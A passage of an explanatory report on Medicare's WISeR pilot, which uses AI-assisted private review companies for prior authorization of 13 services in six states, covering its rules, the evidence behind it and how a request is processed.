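# Medicare's AI prior authorization pilot in six states (the WISeR Model)

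## What is the pilot, and whom does it affect?

The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model, or WISeR, is a six-year pilot in Medicare, the US federal health insurance program for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. It applies to 13 medical services in six states: Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Before providing one of these services, doctors and hospitals in those states can ask whether Medicare will pay for it. A technology company answers with the help of artificial intelligence. If they do not ask, they can still treat the patient, but the company reviews the claim before Medicare pays it.

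Under the pilot, private companies now check whether a treatment meets Medicare's coverage rules, which have not changed, before Medicare pays for it. The companies earn a share of the spending their refusals avert. Software may approve a request by itself, but a human clinician must review every refusal.

### Medicare and its rules

WISeR applies only to Original Medicare, which the government runs and which pays doctors, hospitals and suppliers for each service they provide. People who qualify for Medicare can instead choose a Medicare Advantage plan run by a private insurer. Original Medicare had 33.1 million people in 2024, down from 37.8 million in 2019, as more people moved to Medicare Advantage, according to *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* (2026), an analysis of Medicare claims by KFF, a health policy research organization.

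The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, is conducting the pilot through its Innovation Center. The center tests new ways of paying for and delivering care that might lower spending without lowering quality. Section 1115A of the Social Security Act, the law behind the center, also allows the government to waive certain parts of Medicare law for a test. CMS's official notice of the pilot, *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025), waives provisions that limit the agency's use of prior authorization, along with anything in them that might restrict who carries it out.

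CMS hires regional companies, officially Medicare Administrative Contractors (MACs), to process claims. These Medicare contractors pay or deny bills from doctors and hospitals in their region, handle the first appeals, and write some of the rules.

By law, Medicare may pay only for care that is "reasonable and necessary" to diagnose or treat an illness or injury. That phrase is too general to settle most individual cases, so CMS publishes national coverage determinations, which set the conditions under which Medicare pays for a service anywhere in the country, and Medicare's regional contractors publish local ones. The review companies apply these existing determinations. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Provider and Supplier Operational Guide* (2025), which the agency has revised several times, turns them into lists of the records a doctor must send in. For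 arthroscopic surgery on an arthritic knee, which falls under a national determination, the records must show symptoms other than pain, such as locking or catching. For epidural steroid injections, which fall under local determinations, the March 2026 version of the guide required in most cases at least four weeks of pain and evidence that simpler treatment had failed or that the patient could not tolerate it. The American College of Radiology has since told its members that version 6.0 of the guide changed the documentation requirements for these injections.

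Local determinations differ between regions, and a region may have none for a particular treatment. This has already affected the pilot, because a review company needs a written rule to judge requests against.

### Prior authorization before 2026

In prior authorization, a payer checks whether a service meets the coverage rules before the patient receives it. In WISeR, this review usually ends in an approval or a refusal. CMS calls an approval a "provisional affirmation", a preliminary finding that a future claim is likely to meet Medicare's rules. It calls a refusal a "non-affirmation", the opposite finding. Neither is a final decision on a claim, since no claim exists yet.

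Prior authorization is routine in Medicare Advantage but was rare in Original Medicare. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025), the document that invited companies to apply, lists where Original Medicare already used it: certain hospital outpatient services, repeated non-emergency ambulance trips, and some medical equipment and supplies. The outpatient services included eyelid surgery, botulinum toxin injections and the closing of varicose veins, which can be medical or cosmetic depending on the patient.

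Prior authorization was much rarer in Original Medicare than in Medicare Advantage in 2023. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Medicare Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model* cites KFF's figures of 1.8 prior authorization decisions per person in Medicare Advantage that year and 0.01 per person in Original Medicare, or about one for every hundred people. Less than 1% of Original Medicare's spending under Part B, which covers doctors' services and outpatient care, was subject to prior authorization that year, according to Ohio State University's *New Medicare coverage model broadens prior authorization requirements*.

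The administration announced the pilot at an awkward time. That same week in 2025, it also announced a pledge by dozens of private insurers to require prior authorization less often.

### Dates, states and companies

CMS (2025) announced WISeR on June 27, 2025, and published the official notice on July 1. Technology companies had until July 25 to apply. CMS named the six selected companies on November 6, less than two months before the pilot's start.

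The pilot formally began on January 1, 2026. Doctors and hospitals could send in requests from January 5, for procedures on or after January 15. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the gap was meant to leave time to process requests and schedule the procedures that the companies approved. The pilot is due to run until December 31, 2031, in two three-year periods. Reviews were still under way in September 2026, when Noridian's *WISeR Connection* (2026), a Medicare contractor's newsletter for Arizona and Washington, advised doctors on how to file requests correctly.

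| State | Review company | Medicare contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Zyter | Noridian |
| New Jersey | Genzeon | Novitas |
| Ohio | Innovaccer | CGS |
| Oklahoma | Humata Health | Novitas |
| Texas | Cohere Health | Novitas |
| Washington | Virtix Health | Noridian |

CMS first planned to have one company for each of the four contractor regions involved, but ended up with one for each state. Applicants needed experience managing prior authorization for other payers, such as Medicare Advantage plans, and the technology to speed it up. WISeR is the first Innovation Center test whose only official "participants" are technology companies. The term can mislead because it leaves out most of the people the pilot affects, including the doctors, hospitals and patients, who did not apply to join. A doctor in the six states who bills Original Medicare for a listed service cannot opt out, and can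 only choose between a review before the procedure and a review after it.

CMS chose the states in large part so that it could measure the pilot's effects. It wanted contractor regions that also include states outside the pilot, so that it could compare, say, Texas with a neighbor served by the same Medicare contractor. It also looked for enough procedures to give precise estimates, high past spending on the listed services, and some geographic spread.

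### The services

CMS picked services that already had published coverage rules, that are typically elective and not the first treatment a doctor would try, and that involve enough patients or money for a test to show measurable results. It also considered earlier reports of fraud or overuse. As of March 2026, the pilot covered 13 services.

| Service | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Arthroscopic washing-out and trimming of the knee | Osteoarthritis of the knee with symptoms such as locking or catching |
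| Destruction of part of the trigeminal nerve (officially "induced lesions of nerve tracts") | Trigeminal neuralgia, a severe facial pain, when medication has failed |
| Vagus nerve stimulator, an implant that sends pulses to a nerve in the neck | Epilepsy that drugs do not control; also severe depression, within approved trials |
| Phrenic nerve stimulator, an implant that makes the diaphragm contract | Central sleep apnea, and breathing failure after damage to the brainstem or upper spinal cord |
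| Spinal cord stimulator (officially "electrical nerve stimulators") | Chronic pain that other treatments have not relieved |
| Incontinence control devices, such as slings and artificial sphincters | Leakage of urine under physical stress, for example on coughing |
| Sacral nerve stimulator, an implant near the base of the spine | Urge incontinence, very frequent urination, or inability to empty the bladder |
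| Penile implant (officially "diagnosis and treatment of impotence") | Erectile dysfunction after other treatments have failed |
| Bone cement for a collapsed vertebra (vertebral augmentation) | Painful spinal fractures from osteoporosis or cancer |
| Epidural steroid injection | Pain from irritated or compressed spinal nerves |
| Cervical fusion, the joining of bones in the neck | An unstable neck after injury, tumor, infection or deformity |
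| Hypoglossal nerve stimulator, an implant that moves the tongue during sleep | Obstructive sleep apnea in people for whom a breathing mask has not worked |
| Skin substitutes, sheets of bioengineered or tissue-based material | Diabetic foot ulcers and venous leg ulcers that have not healed |

Several of these entries cover less than their names suggest. The pilot includes only one billing code for cervical fusion, because two others were already in CMS's older prior authorization program for hospital outpatient departments and the agency did not want the programs to overlap. Likewise, the pilot covers spinal cord stimulators that a surgeon places by opening the spine, but not electrodes inserted through the skin, which belong to the older program. When an implant involves a trial period with a temporary device, only the permanent implant is subject to review. The pilot does not cover replacing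 an existing vagus nerve stimulator.

### Why the counts differ

Counts of the services WISeR covers include 13, 14, 17 and 41. They differ mostly because sources counted different things or counted on different dates.

The July 2025 notice had 15 headings. The last, skin substitutes, had two separate local coverage determinations listed under it, so counting these as well as the headings gives 17. The Lown Institute's *Overuse costs Medicare billions. Will WISeR be the fix we need?* took its list from the notice and probably got its figure of "17 kinds of services" this way.

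CMS then postponed two of the 15 services. The first was deep brain stimulation, which uses an implant to treat Parkinson's disease and essential tremor. Surgeons commonly perform it in two stages, and the billing codes for the first stage were on Medicare's list of procedures that it pays for only for hospital inpatients, which the pilot excludes. The second was image-guided lumbar decompression, a procedure to relieve pressure on nerves in a narrowed lower spine. Medicare covers it through several approved clinical studies, and CMS judged that this made review hard to operate. CMS may add both services later. Its *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Provider Factsheet* still lists 14 services because it dates from between the two postponements.

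The number 41 in a Brown University account of the pilot is most likely a count of billing codes. Doctors bill Medicare by code, and one service may have several codes, depending on the part of the body or the technique. Epidural steroid injections, for example, have six. The March 2026 guide lists 41 codes across the 13 services. So the pilot can correctly be described as having 15 planned services, 13 services in force or 41 codes, and 13 is the number to use for its first year.

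The pilot covers 13 items and services in New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma and Texas, but only 12 in Arizona and Washington. The difference is skin substitutes, which the pilot covers only where a local coverage determination for them is in force. One was due to take effect in Arizona and Washington on January 1, 2026, but CMS withdrew it in late December. The list that Virtix Health gives to doctors in Washington therefore omits skin substitutes.

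### Who is affected

The pilot applies only to treatment given in the six states, wherever the patient lives. For example, it applies to a Pennsylvania resident who has a spinal injection in New Jersey, one of the six. The treatment must also take place in a hospital outpatient department, an outpatient surgery center, a doctor's office or the patient's home.

CMS excludes from the pilot emergency care, procedures that Medicare covers only for hospital inpatients, and services whose delay would put patients at substantial risk. The pilot does not affect people in Medicare Advantage, although their own plans may well require prior authorization for the same procedures. Claims under the Veterans Affairs system, the Indian Health Service and the separate Medicare arrangement for railroad workers are exempt.

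KFF found from claims data that 6.4 million people in Original Medicare, or 19.3% of everyone in the program, lived in the six states in 2024. This matches a figure for the number of people covered by the pilot that reportedly originated with the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. These people could come under review if they needed one of the listed services, but most will not need one in any given year. About 207,500 people in the six states received a listed service in 2024, roughly one in 31 of the 6.4 million. That count is slightly too high for 2026 because KFF's list included the two postponed procedures, as well as skin substitutes in Arizona and Washington, where the pilot excludes them.

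Nearly 1.1 million people in Original Medicare nationwide received one of the pilot's listed services in 2024. Of these, 86% were treated for orthopedic pain, a group of treatments that includes spinal injections, neck fusions and knee procedures, while 9.3% received skin substitutes. Use also varies by state. In Washington, 24 of every 1,000 people in Original Medicare had a listed service that year, compared with 43 in Arizona.

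Medicare spent $12.3 billion on the listed services nationwide in 2024, about 5.3% of its Part B spending in Original Medicare. Skin substitutes accounted for 83% of that $12.3 billion. Under a separate change, from January 1, 2026, CMS pays a fixed rate of about $127 per square centimeter for most uses of these products, compared with an average of $1,470 in 2024. It expects its spending on them to fall by nearly 90%. The cut applies in every state, including those outside the pilot. KFF therefore expected WISeR itself to have a modest effect in its first year. That seems right for total spending, but it doesn't account for how a refusal affects someone waiting for an operation.

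CMS has kept the option to add services, regions and companies to the pilot in later years. It said the short first list would let everyone work through the practical problems before the pilot grew.

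## Why did Medicare want prior authorization, and what evidence did it have?

Original Medicare pays doctors and hospitals for each service, so those who do more earn more. For most services, it pays first and reviews the medical records later, if at all. CMS justifies the pilot by arguing that this leaves Medicare's coverage rules poorly enforced. For example, a national coverage determination may exclude an operation for patients whose only symptom is pain, but a claim form does not show whether the patient had other symptoms.

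Supporters can make a strong case that a check before the procedure protects patients as well as the budget. The pilot adds no new coverage rules, and a doctor who already follows the existing ones should have the necessary records. If Medicare pays wrongly, it has to recover the money afterward, sometimes by suing a company that has closed or spent it. Patients usually owe 20% of the price of outpatient care, so an unnecessary implant costs them money as well as putting them through surgery. In its request for applications, CMS also cites research suggesting that treatment by doctors and companies later prosecuted for fraud or abuse may have contributed to as many as 6,700 premature deaths in Original Medicare.

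### How much waste is there?

CMS says that waste, which it defines as spending that could be cut without making care or health worse, accounts for about 25% of health spending in the United States. That figure covers all payers, not just Medicare. One of CMS's two sources, *Waste in the US Health Care System* (2019) by Shrank, Rogstad and Parekh, puts the total at $760 billion to $935 billion a year. The largest category was administrative complexity, at about $266 billion, followed by excessive prices. Overtreatment and low-value care came to between $76 billion and $101 billion, roughly a tenth of the total, and fraud and abuse came to somewhat less. Prior authorization could plausibly reduce overtreatment, low-value care, fraud and abuse, but it adds to administrative work, which is already the largest category.

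The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress, gives a much smaller estimate. Its *Data Book* (2024), which CMS cites, estimates that Original Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion in 2022 on low-value services, meaning those with little or no clinical benefit or whose risks outweigh their likely benefit. That is between 0.2% and 0.6% of the $1.03 trillion that Medicare as a whole, including Medicare Advantage, spent in 2023.

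The update in MedPAC's *A Data Book* (2026) gives almost the same range for 2023, $2.0 billion to $5.9 billion. MedPAC searched all of that year's claims for 31 services that researchers had identified as often low-value, and the range comes from using two definitions of each service. The broader definition captures more unnecessary care but also wrongly includes some appropriate care, while the narrower one reduces that error but misses more unnecessary care. Between 23% and 37% of people in Original Medicare received at least one of these services.

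Only three of the 31 correspond closely to services in the pilot.

| Service, as MedPAC measured it | Spending in 2023, narrower definition | Spending in 2023, broader definition |
|---|---|---|
| Spinal injection for low back pain | $478 million | $1,293 million |
| Vertebral augmentation for osteoporotic fractures | $303 million | $308 million |
| Arthroscopic surgery for knee osteoarthritis | $21 million | $136 million |
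| All 31 services | $1,990 million | $5,929 million |

Together the three cost between $0.8 billion and $1.7 billion nationwide, and the six pilot states account for only part of that. Other large items on MedPAC's list, such as stents and stress tests for stable heart disease, are not in the pilot. Skin substitutes, which made up most of the spending on the pilot's services in 2024, are not among the 31 measures.

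Supporters can fairly reply that the estimate is too low. MedPAC acknowledges this, since it counted only 31 services and left out the follow-up tests and procedures that an unnecessary service can lead to. The two figures for knee surgery also differ widely because claims data cannot reliably separate justified operations from unjustified ones. Someone reading the medical record has a better chance of doing so, which supports the case for prior authorization.

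### The ambulance program

CMS's best evidence comes from a program for ambulance rides. Some people with kidney failure travel to dialysis three times a week. Medicare pays for an ambulance only if the patient is confined to bed and cannot safely travel another way, or otherwise needs one for medical reasons. Medicare spent $7.7 billion on 37.5 million regular dialysis rides between 2003 and 2017, according to *Ambulance Taxis* (Eliason, League and colleagues, 2025). Many of the rides did not meet Medicare's rules.

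In December 2014 CMS introduced prior authorization for regularly scheduled, non-emergency ambulance rides in New Jersey, Pennsylvania and South Carolina. It added five more states and the District of Columbia in January 2016. Ambulance companies could choose a review before the service or after it, as doctors can under WISeR.

Asher, Contreary and colleagues (2021) assessed the results for CMS in *Evaluation of the Medicare Prior Authorization Model for RSNAT* (RSNAT is the agency's abbreviation for these rides). They compared the program's states with 13 others from 2012 to 2019. Since few people use such rides, they studied only patients with kidney failure or severe pressure ulcers, about 604,000 in the program's states and 1.1 million elsewhere. They measured how much each outcome changed after the program began, then subtracted the change in the comparison states. This method, called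 difference-in-differences, gives a fair estimate if the two groups would otherwise have continued to follow the same trend, as they had before the program.

Use of the rides fell by 72%, which saved about $746 million. Total Medicare spending on these patients fell by 2.4%, or $381 per person per quarter, although it rose for those with pressure ulcers but not kidney failure. The researchers found no increase in deaths, emergency department visits or unplanned hospital admissions.

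In interviews and surveys, participants reported that some patients learned shortly before an appointment that Medicare would not cover the ride, and had to cancel or find another way to get there. Some dialysis staff reported delayed or missed treatments. Most of the doctors, patients, dialysis workers and ambulance companies who took part thought the program could harm some vulnerable people. Asher and colleagues concluded that the program might harm individuals even though the claims data showed no harm overall, and they recommended continued monitoring.

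They also expected smaller savings elsewhere. CMS had picked the first three states for their unusually heavy use of these ambulance rides, and the program saved $481 per patient per quarter on ambulances there, compared with $112 in the states added later. CMS also favored states with high past spending on the listed services when it chose where to run WISeR, so savings there may overstate what a national program would achieve.

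The ambulance program became national. According to CMS's *Prior Authorization of Repetitive, Scheduled Non-Emergent Ambulance Transport*, the agency's chief actuary certified in March 2018 that extending it would lower Medicare's net spending. CMS announced the extension in September 2020, but the pandemic delayed it until December 2021. National spending on the rides was $164 million from April to September 2021 and $81 million in the same months of 2024, according to CMS's *Prior Authorization and Pre-Claim Review Program Stats for Fiscal Year 2024* (2025).

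Outside researchers have reached similar conclusions. Eliason and colleagues compared the effects of lawsuits and prior authorization, using the fact that they began at different times in different places. Moist (2026) reports in *Ambulance Taxis*, a summary for the University of Illinois's business school, that prior authorization sharply reduced the abuse without compromising patients' care.

This is good evidence that prior authorization can stop widespread abuse of a service, but weaker evidence about operations and implants. A patient who lost the ambulance could often still reach dialysis by taxi, by wheelchair van or with a relative. But if a review company refuses a bladder stimulator, the patient may go without the treatment. Deaths and hospital admissions would also be poor measures of the harm, since someone can remain incontinent or in pain for years without being hospitalized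 or dying.

Not every denial shows that a service was unnecessary. In fiscal year 2024, Medicare contractors denied 14,268 ambulance items in pre-payment review. In 11,953 of those cases, the ambulance company had not sent the records.

### The hospital outpatient program

CMS began requiring prior authorization for five hospital outpatient services in July 2020: eyelid surgery, botulinum toxin injections, removal of excess abdominal skin, nose surgery and varicose vein closure. To support WISeR, CMS points out that April-to-September spending on these services fell from $51 million in 2019 to $35 million in 2023.

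The figures are right, but the comparison makes the effect look clearer than it is. Spending had already dropped to $22 million from April to September 2020, when the pandemic halted many elective procedures and the program was in force for only three of the six months. It then recovered to between $35 million and $38 million per half-year and stayed there. In the most recent half-year, April to September 2024, it was $38 million, 25% less than in 2019.

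Original Medicare also lost about 12% of its members between 2019 and 2024, by KFF's count, so spending per person on the five services fell by only about 15%. CMS published no comparison group, and the program applied nationwide, so no unaffected states can serve as one. Some lasting reduction seems likely, but it is uncertain how much of it came from prior authorization.

CMS later extended the program to procedures much closer to those in WISeR. In July 2021 it added spinal stimulators and neck fusion with disc removal. Spending on the two was $91 million from October 2019 to March 2020, just before the pandemic, and $72 million from April to September 2024. In July 2023 CMS added injections and nerve treatments for the small joints of the spine. Spending on those fell from $120 million in the six months ending in March 2023 to $86 million in the same months a year later, then rose to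 $98 million. These reductions are smaller than the one for ambulances, and they also lack a comparison group.

The quality of the decisions looks better. CMS's *Prior Authorization and Pre-Claim Review Program Stats for Fiscal Year 2023* (2025) reports that contractors approved 73.9% of outpatient requests. A separate contractor checked 2,063 decisions and agreed with 99.1% of them. This suggests reviewers applied Medicare's rules consistently, but it does not show how patients fared after a refusal. CMS has not published an evaluation of the outpatient program comparable to the one by Asher and colleagues.

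Other experience is mixed. Spending fell in an earlier test of prior authorization for hyperbaric oxygen therapy, in which patients breathe oxygen in a pressurized chamber. CMS still did not make the requirement permanent, because it thought it could save as much in other ways. Spending on certain artificial legs and feet rose after prior authorization began in 2020, and CMS attributes the increase to higher prices and wider coverage. Prior authorization enforces the coverage rules, so it does not necessarily lower spending.

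### The comparison with Medicare Advantage

CMS also notes that people in Medicare Advantage receive 9.2% fewer low-value services than people in Original Medicare, and says that prior authorization and similar controls are probably an important reason. The figure comes from *Comparison of Low-Value Services Among Medicare Advantage and Traditional Medicare Beneficiaries* (2022) by Boudreau, Schwartz and colleagues, which compared members of one large insurer, Humana, with people in Original Medicare. In 2019, people in Humana's plans received about 23 low-value services per 100 people, compared with about 25 in Original Medicare.

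The difference is small, given how much more prior authorization these plans use, and the study could not identify its cause. Medicare Advantage plans also limit which doctors their members can see, and some pay doctors more for keeping costs down. Boudreau and colleagues found fewer low-value services among members whose primary care doctors shared the financial risk of their care. People who choose private plans may also differ from other beneficiaries in ways that claims data don't capture. *Evaluation of Low-Value Services Across Major Medicare Advantage Insurers and Traditional Medicare* (2024) still described the national evidence as limited. The comparison is consistent with CMS's argument but adds little support for it.

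### What CMS had not tested

Medicare's regular contractors reviewed the requests in both the ambulance and the outpatient programs, and they received no share of the money saved by refusals. WISeR pays its review companies a share of those savings, which CMS calls a "novel" arrangement. The earlier results can't show whether this arrangement changes how reviewers decide borderline cases or how hard they try to help doctors correct incomplete requests. CMS plans to audit decisions and cut the pay of companies that perform badly, but the pilot is testing those safeguards too.

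The evidence for the software was also thin, and CMS itself calls it "nascent". The agency relied on a pilot by Blue Cross Blue Shield of Massachusetts, in which an automated system processed 88% of requests for hip and knee procedures in real time. It also cited a study in which a machine-learning model came close to a group of doctors in judging who should have surgery for a narrowed lower spine. CMS (2025) reports that its market research found some Medicare Advantage plans could approve requests almost instantly where the coverage criteria were very clear. Most of this evidence concerns speed, so it gave CMS reason to expect quick approvals for simple cases but little information about the difficult ones that go to a human reviewer.

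These gaps mean that the ambulance results cannot predict how WISeR will perform. They are not in themselves an argument against running the pilot, since a pilot is meant to test something new.

### How CMS chose the services

In choosing services for the list, CMS also looked for ones for which Medicare Advantage plans already required prior authorization. Where it could, it picked services that appeared in published research on low-value care or in Choosing Wisely, a campaign in which medical societies name tests and treatments that doctors should question. It avoided treatments that patients receive repeatedly, such as weekly physical therapy. It also avoided cancer care, where one treatment plan might require several linked requests. It favored services for which software could handle approval with little human help.

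These criteria produced a mixed list. Knee arthroscopy is there because trials found little benefit from it. CMS makes a much weaker claim about others, describing them as costly elective treatments that might be vulnerable to waste or abuse and "may have limited evidence" behind them. Abe Sutton, the director of the Innovation Center, went further when CMS announced the pilot, describing the services in it as low-value and of "minimal benefit" to patients. This is too sweeping for a list that includes stimulators for severe epilepsy and for people who cannot breathe unaided. For such devices, it makes more sense to ask whether a particular patient meets the criteria.

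### The clinical evidence on four services

The evidence is strongest against arthroscopic surgery for knee osteoarthritis. In *A Controlled Trial of Arthroscopic Surgery for Osteoarthritis of the Knee* (2002), Moseley and colleagues randomly assigned 180 patients to have the joint washed out, to have it washed out and trimmed, or to have a sham operation in which the surgeon only cut the skin. Over two years, neither real operation relieved pain or improved movement more than the sham. CMS restricted coverage of the surgery in 2004. Critics of the 2002 trial objected that one surgeon had done all the operations, mostly on male veterans, but a Canadian trial in 2008 also found no benefit from adding surgery to physical therapy and medication.

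Medicare may still pay for knee arthroscopy in patients with symptoms such as catching, but an international panel writing in the *BMJ* in 2017 recommended against it for nearly everyone with a degenerative knee, including most patients with such symptoms. The American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons also advises against washing out and trimming an arthritic knee, but it accepts a related operation, removing torn cartilage, for some patients with milder arthritis when other treatment has failed. Medicare's rule is more generous than much of the expert advice, so a reviewer who applies the rule correctly will approve some operations that many specialists would not recommend.

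Trials conflict on vertebral augmentation, in which a doctor injects cement into a collapsed bone in the spine. Two trials published in 2009, one led by Buchbinder and one by Kallmes, found no meaningful difference in pain between the procedure and a sham version. Supporters replied that many patients' fractures were months old and perhaps already healing. Clark and colleagues therefore enrolled 120 people with severe pain from fractures less than six weeks old in their VAPOUR trial (2016). After two weeks, 44% of those who received cement had mild pain or none, compared with 21% of those who had a sham procedure. But in 2018 the VERTOS IV trial, which enrolled 180 patients with recent fractures, again found no significant advantage over a sham.

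Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, concluded in 2018 that the procedure had no important benefit, but many of the specialists who perform it still recommend it for recent, very painful fractures. Some also cite lower death rates among Medicare patients who had it, though doctors may be more likely to offer it to healthier patients. Medicare's local rules are broadly in line with these specialists' view and limit coverage to recent fractures with substantial pain. There is a good case for reviewing records here because so much depends on the age of the fracture and the severity of the pain.

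Epidural steroid injections seem to help some people a little, for a short time. In *A Randomized Trial of Epidural Glucocorticoid Injections for Spinal Stenosis* (2014), Friedly and colleagues gave 400 patients with a narrowed lower spine injections of an anesthetic, with or without a steroid. After six weeks, the steroid had made no significant difference to leg pain or disability. For sciatica, pain that runs down the leg from an irritated nerve, a 2020 Cochrane review of 25 trials found that injections reduced leg pain by an average of about 5 points on a 100-point scale in the short term. Many patients would barely notice a change of that size, though a few may benefit more.

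In 2025 another *BMJ* panel recommended against these injections for spinal pain lasting three months or more. Societies of pain specialists objected that the panel had combined different techniques and kinds of patients. The panel's advice does not cover people with recent sciatica, whom Medicare's rules allow to have an injection after four weeks. MedPAC's measure is not conclusive either, because it covers injections for low back pain, while the pilot covers injections for pain from a compressed or irritated nerve. Even brief relief may be worth having for someone hoping to postpone surgery or get through a bad month.

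Skin substitutes can help wounds heal. A 2016 Cochrane review of 17 trials found that diabetic foot ulcers were more likely to heal with skin grafts or tissue replacements than with standard care alone, although many of the trials had weaknesses. But results for one product are little evidence of how well another works. A 2020 assessment for the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality identified 76 products on the US market but only 22 randomized trials that met its standards.

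Spending on these products grew far faster than the evidence for them. Medicare paid about $250 million for them in 2019 and more than $10 billion in 2024, while the number of patients roughly doubled, so most of the increase came from higher prices and larger quantities per patient. Medicare based its payment for each product on the manufacturer's reported price, and doctors who bought at a discount could keep the difference, so they could earn more from an expensive product than from a cheaper one. Prior authorization can stop a doctor from using these products on a wound that does not qualify, but it does not lower the price when the wound qualifies. The fixed payment rate that began in January 2026 addresses the price more directly.

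### The insurers' pledge

On Monday, June 23, 2025, federal health officials celebrated a voluntary pledge by private insurers to reform prior authorization. The insurers promised to require it for fewer services, explain refusals more clearly and, by 2027, answer at least 80% of complete electronic requests in real time. CMS announced WISeR that Friday. Critics saw a clear contradiction, because the administration had just congratulated insurers for cutting back a practice it was about to extend to Original Medicare. Healthcare Dive, a trade publication, later noted the same contrast.

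CMS said the pilot "builds on" the changes it had announced on Monday. Both involve faster electronic decisions and require clinicians to review refusals made on medical grounds. But Medicare Advantage already used prior authorization far more than Original Medicare did. In 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers received nearly 53 million prior authorization requests, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*. Original Medicare received about 625,000. A person could consistently think that private insurers review too much and Original Medicare reviews too little.

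That answers the charge of contradiction. Still, for a pain clinic in Ohio, the pledge might reduce paperwork for privately insured patients, but the pilot can only add paperwork for those in Original Medicare, who rarely needed prior authorization before.

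## What happens to a request, step by step?

Suppose a pain specialist in Columbus, Ohio, wants to give an epidural steroid injection to a 72-year-old woman in Original Medicare. A slipped disc is pressing on a nerve in her lower back, and pain has run down her left leg for two months. Before 2026, the doctor would have given the injection in the office and billed CGS, the Medicare contractor for Ohio, which would usually have paid without seeing the patient's records. Now the doctor can ask Innovaccer, Ohio's review company, for approval before the injection, or give it first and let Innovaccer review the claim. This doctor asks first.

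### Sending the request

If a doctor gives an injection in the office, the request covers the doctor's own claim. If the doctor gives it in a hospital outpatient department or a surgery center, the request covers the facility's claim, and the doctor does not need a separate request, according to CGS's *WISeR Model Q&As*. The doctor can still file the request on the facility's behalf. The rules also allow a billing company to file it, and many practices use one for this work.

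The request form identifies the patient, the doctor, the diagnosis, the billing code and the place of treatment. The doctor attaches records to show that the patient meets each of Medicare's conditions for the injection. The table applies the conditions in the March 2026 version of CMS's provider guide to this patient, although CMS has since changed some of the requirements.

| What Medicare requires | What this patient's records might contain |
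|---|---|
| A condition the injection can treat, such as nerve pain from a slipped disc | Examination notes and an MRI scan showing the disc against the nerve |
| Pain that greatly affects her quality of life or function | A score on a pain or disability scale, which the doctor will repeat at follow-up |
| At least four weeks of pain, and simpler treatment that failed or that she could not tolerate | Notes on two months of pain despite physical therapy and anti-inflammatory drugs |
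| No more than four sessions in 12 months for one region of the spine | A plan for a single injection |
| An accepted technique | The level of the spine, the route of the needle and the type of imaging that will guide it |
| Other treatment alongside the injection | A home exercise program and medication |
| Nothing that would make the injection unsafe | A note that she has no infection and no compression of the spinal cord |

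Someone with pain from acute shingles can skip the four-week wait. A patient returning for another injection usually needs evidence that the last one improved pain or function by at least half for three months. Collecting and sending these records takes staff time, which the practice pays for.

The practice can send the request directly to Innovaccer through its website, by fax, or through esMD, an electronic system that Medicare uses to exchange medical records. It can also send the request to CGS by website, fax or mail, and CGS should forward it within one calendar day "or as soon as practicable". Innovaccer says its own website is often the fastest option. The two websites are not connected, so a practice that files through CGS has to ask CGS for updates on the request.

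### The eligibility check

Innovaccer first checks that the request belongs in the pilot. The service must be on the list, the doctor must be eligible and practice in Ohio, and the patient must have Original Medicare and a valid Medicare number. If any check fails, Innovaccer dismisses the request without considering whether she needs the injection.

Small errors can get a request dismissed. After the first three days of requests, CGS's *WISeR Tips & Tricks* (2026) told practices to leave out the patient's middle initial, which could interfere with the eligibility check, and not to list codes for related services. Dismissals were still common months later. The Ohio State Medical Association's *CMS WISeR Program* (2026), a set of slides that Innovaccer presented in August, reports that about 22% of the 45,000 cases logged since May were dismissed, typically because the code was outside the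 pilot or the provider was ineligible.

If the request passes, Innovaccer compares the records with the coverage conditions, using software and clinicians, who must review any refusal.

### Four possible outcomes

| Outcome | What it means | What the doctor can do next |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The request meets Medicare's rules, and Medicare will probably pay the claim | Give the injection within 120 days and bill for it |
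| Partial approval | Some of the billing codes in the request meet the rules and others do not | Go ahead with the approved part and resubmit only the rest |
| Refusal | The request does not meet the rules, or the records do not show that it does | Resubmit, or give the injection and expect Medicare to deny the claim |
| Dismissal | The company has not judged medical need, because the request was a duplicate, lacked valid information or fell outside the pilot | Correct the error and file a new request, or bill as usual if the pilot does not apply |

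Partial approvals began in April 2026. Until then, if a doctor asked to inject at two levels of the spine and the reviewer accepted only one, the company had to refuse the whole request, and the doctor had to file again for the accepted level.

Dismissals and refusals are less distinct than they appear in the table, because a clerical mistake can lead to either. Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), the agency's instructions to the review companies, a company may also refuse a request because it contains technical errors. Innovaccer cannot reverse a dismissal, even a mistaken one, so the practice has to submit a new request.

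### The tracking number and the time limits

Each request needs a tracking number, which links it to the later claim. Medicare's claims system creates the number after CGS enters the request. This can take 24 to 36 hours because the system processes entries in batches. CGS passes the number to Innovaccer, which sends it to the doctor. The decision letter must include the number and explain how to use it in billing, and the patient gets a copy.

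In the May 2026 version of its guide, CMS expects a company to decide a standard request, and any resubmission, within three calendar days of receiving it. The limit is two days if waiting could endanger the patient's life, health or ability to regain maximum function. The company consults a clinician before accepting that a case is urgent. If the company decides the case isn't urgent, it handles it as a standard request. This patient's leg pain would probably not qualify as urgent, and the urgent limit is only a day shorter.

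The review period starts when Innovaccer receives the request, even if the doctor sent it to CGS first. It ends when Innovaccer communicates a decision, even if the tracking number is not ready. Innovaccer counts its three days from receipt of a "complete" request, a condition that CMS's guide does not state.

Suppose the practice faxes the request to CGS on a Monday. CGS forwards it on Tuesday, and Innovaccer decides by Friday. CGS warns that getting the number may add a day or two before the letter goes out, so the faxed letter may arrive on Saturday or Sunday. The practice has then waited most of a week, even though everyone met the official time limits. Many actual decisions took far longer.

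### If Innovaccer approves

The practice can now schedule the injection. The approval lasts 120 days from the decision, so one dated January 5, 2026, was good through May 4. The practice can reschedule the injection within that period, but a change of doctor or facility requires a new request.

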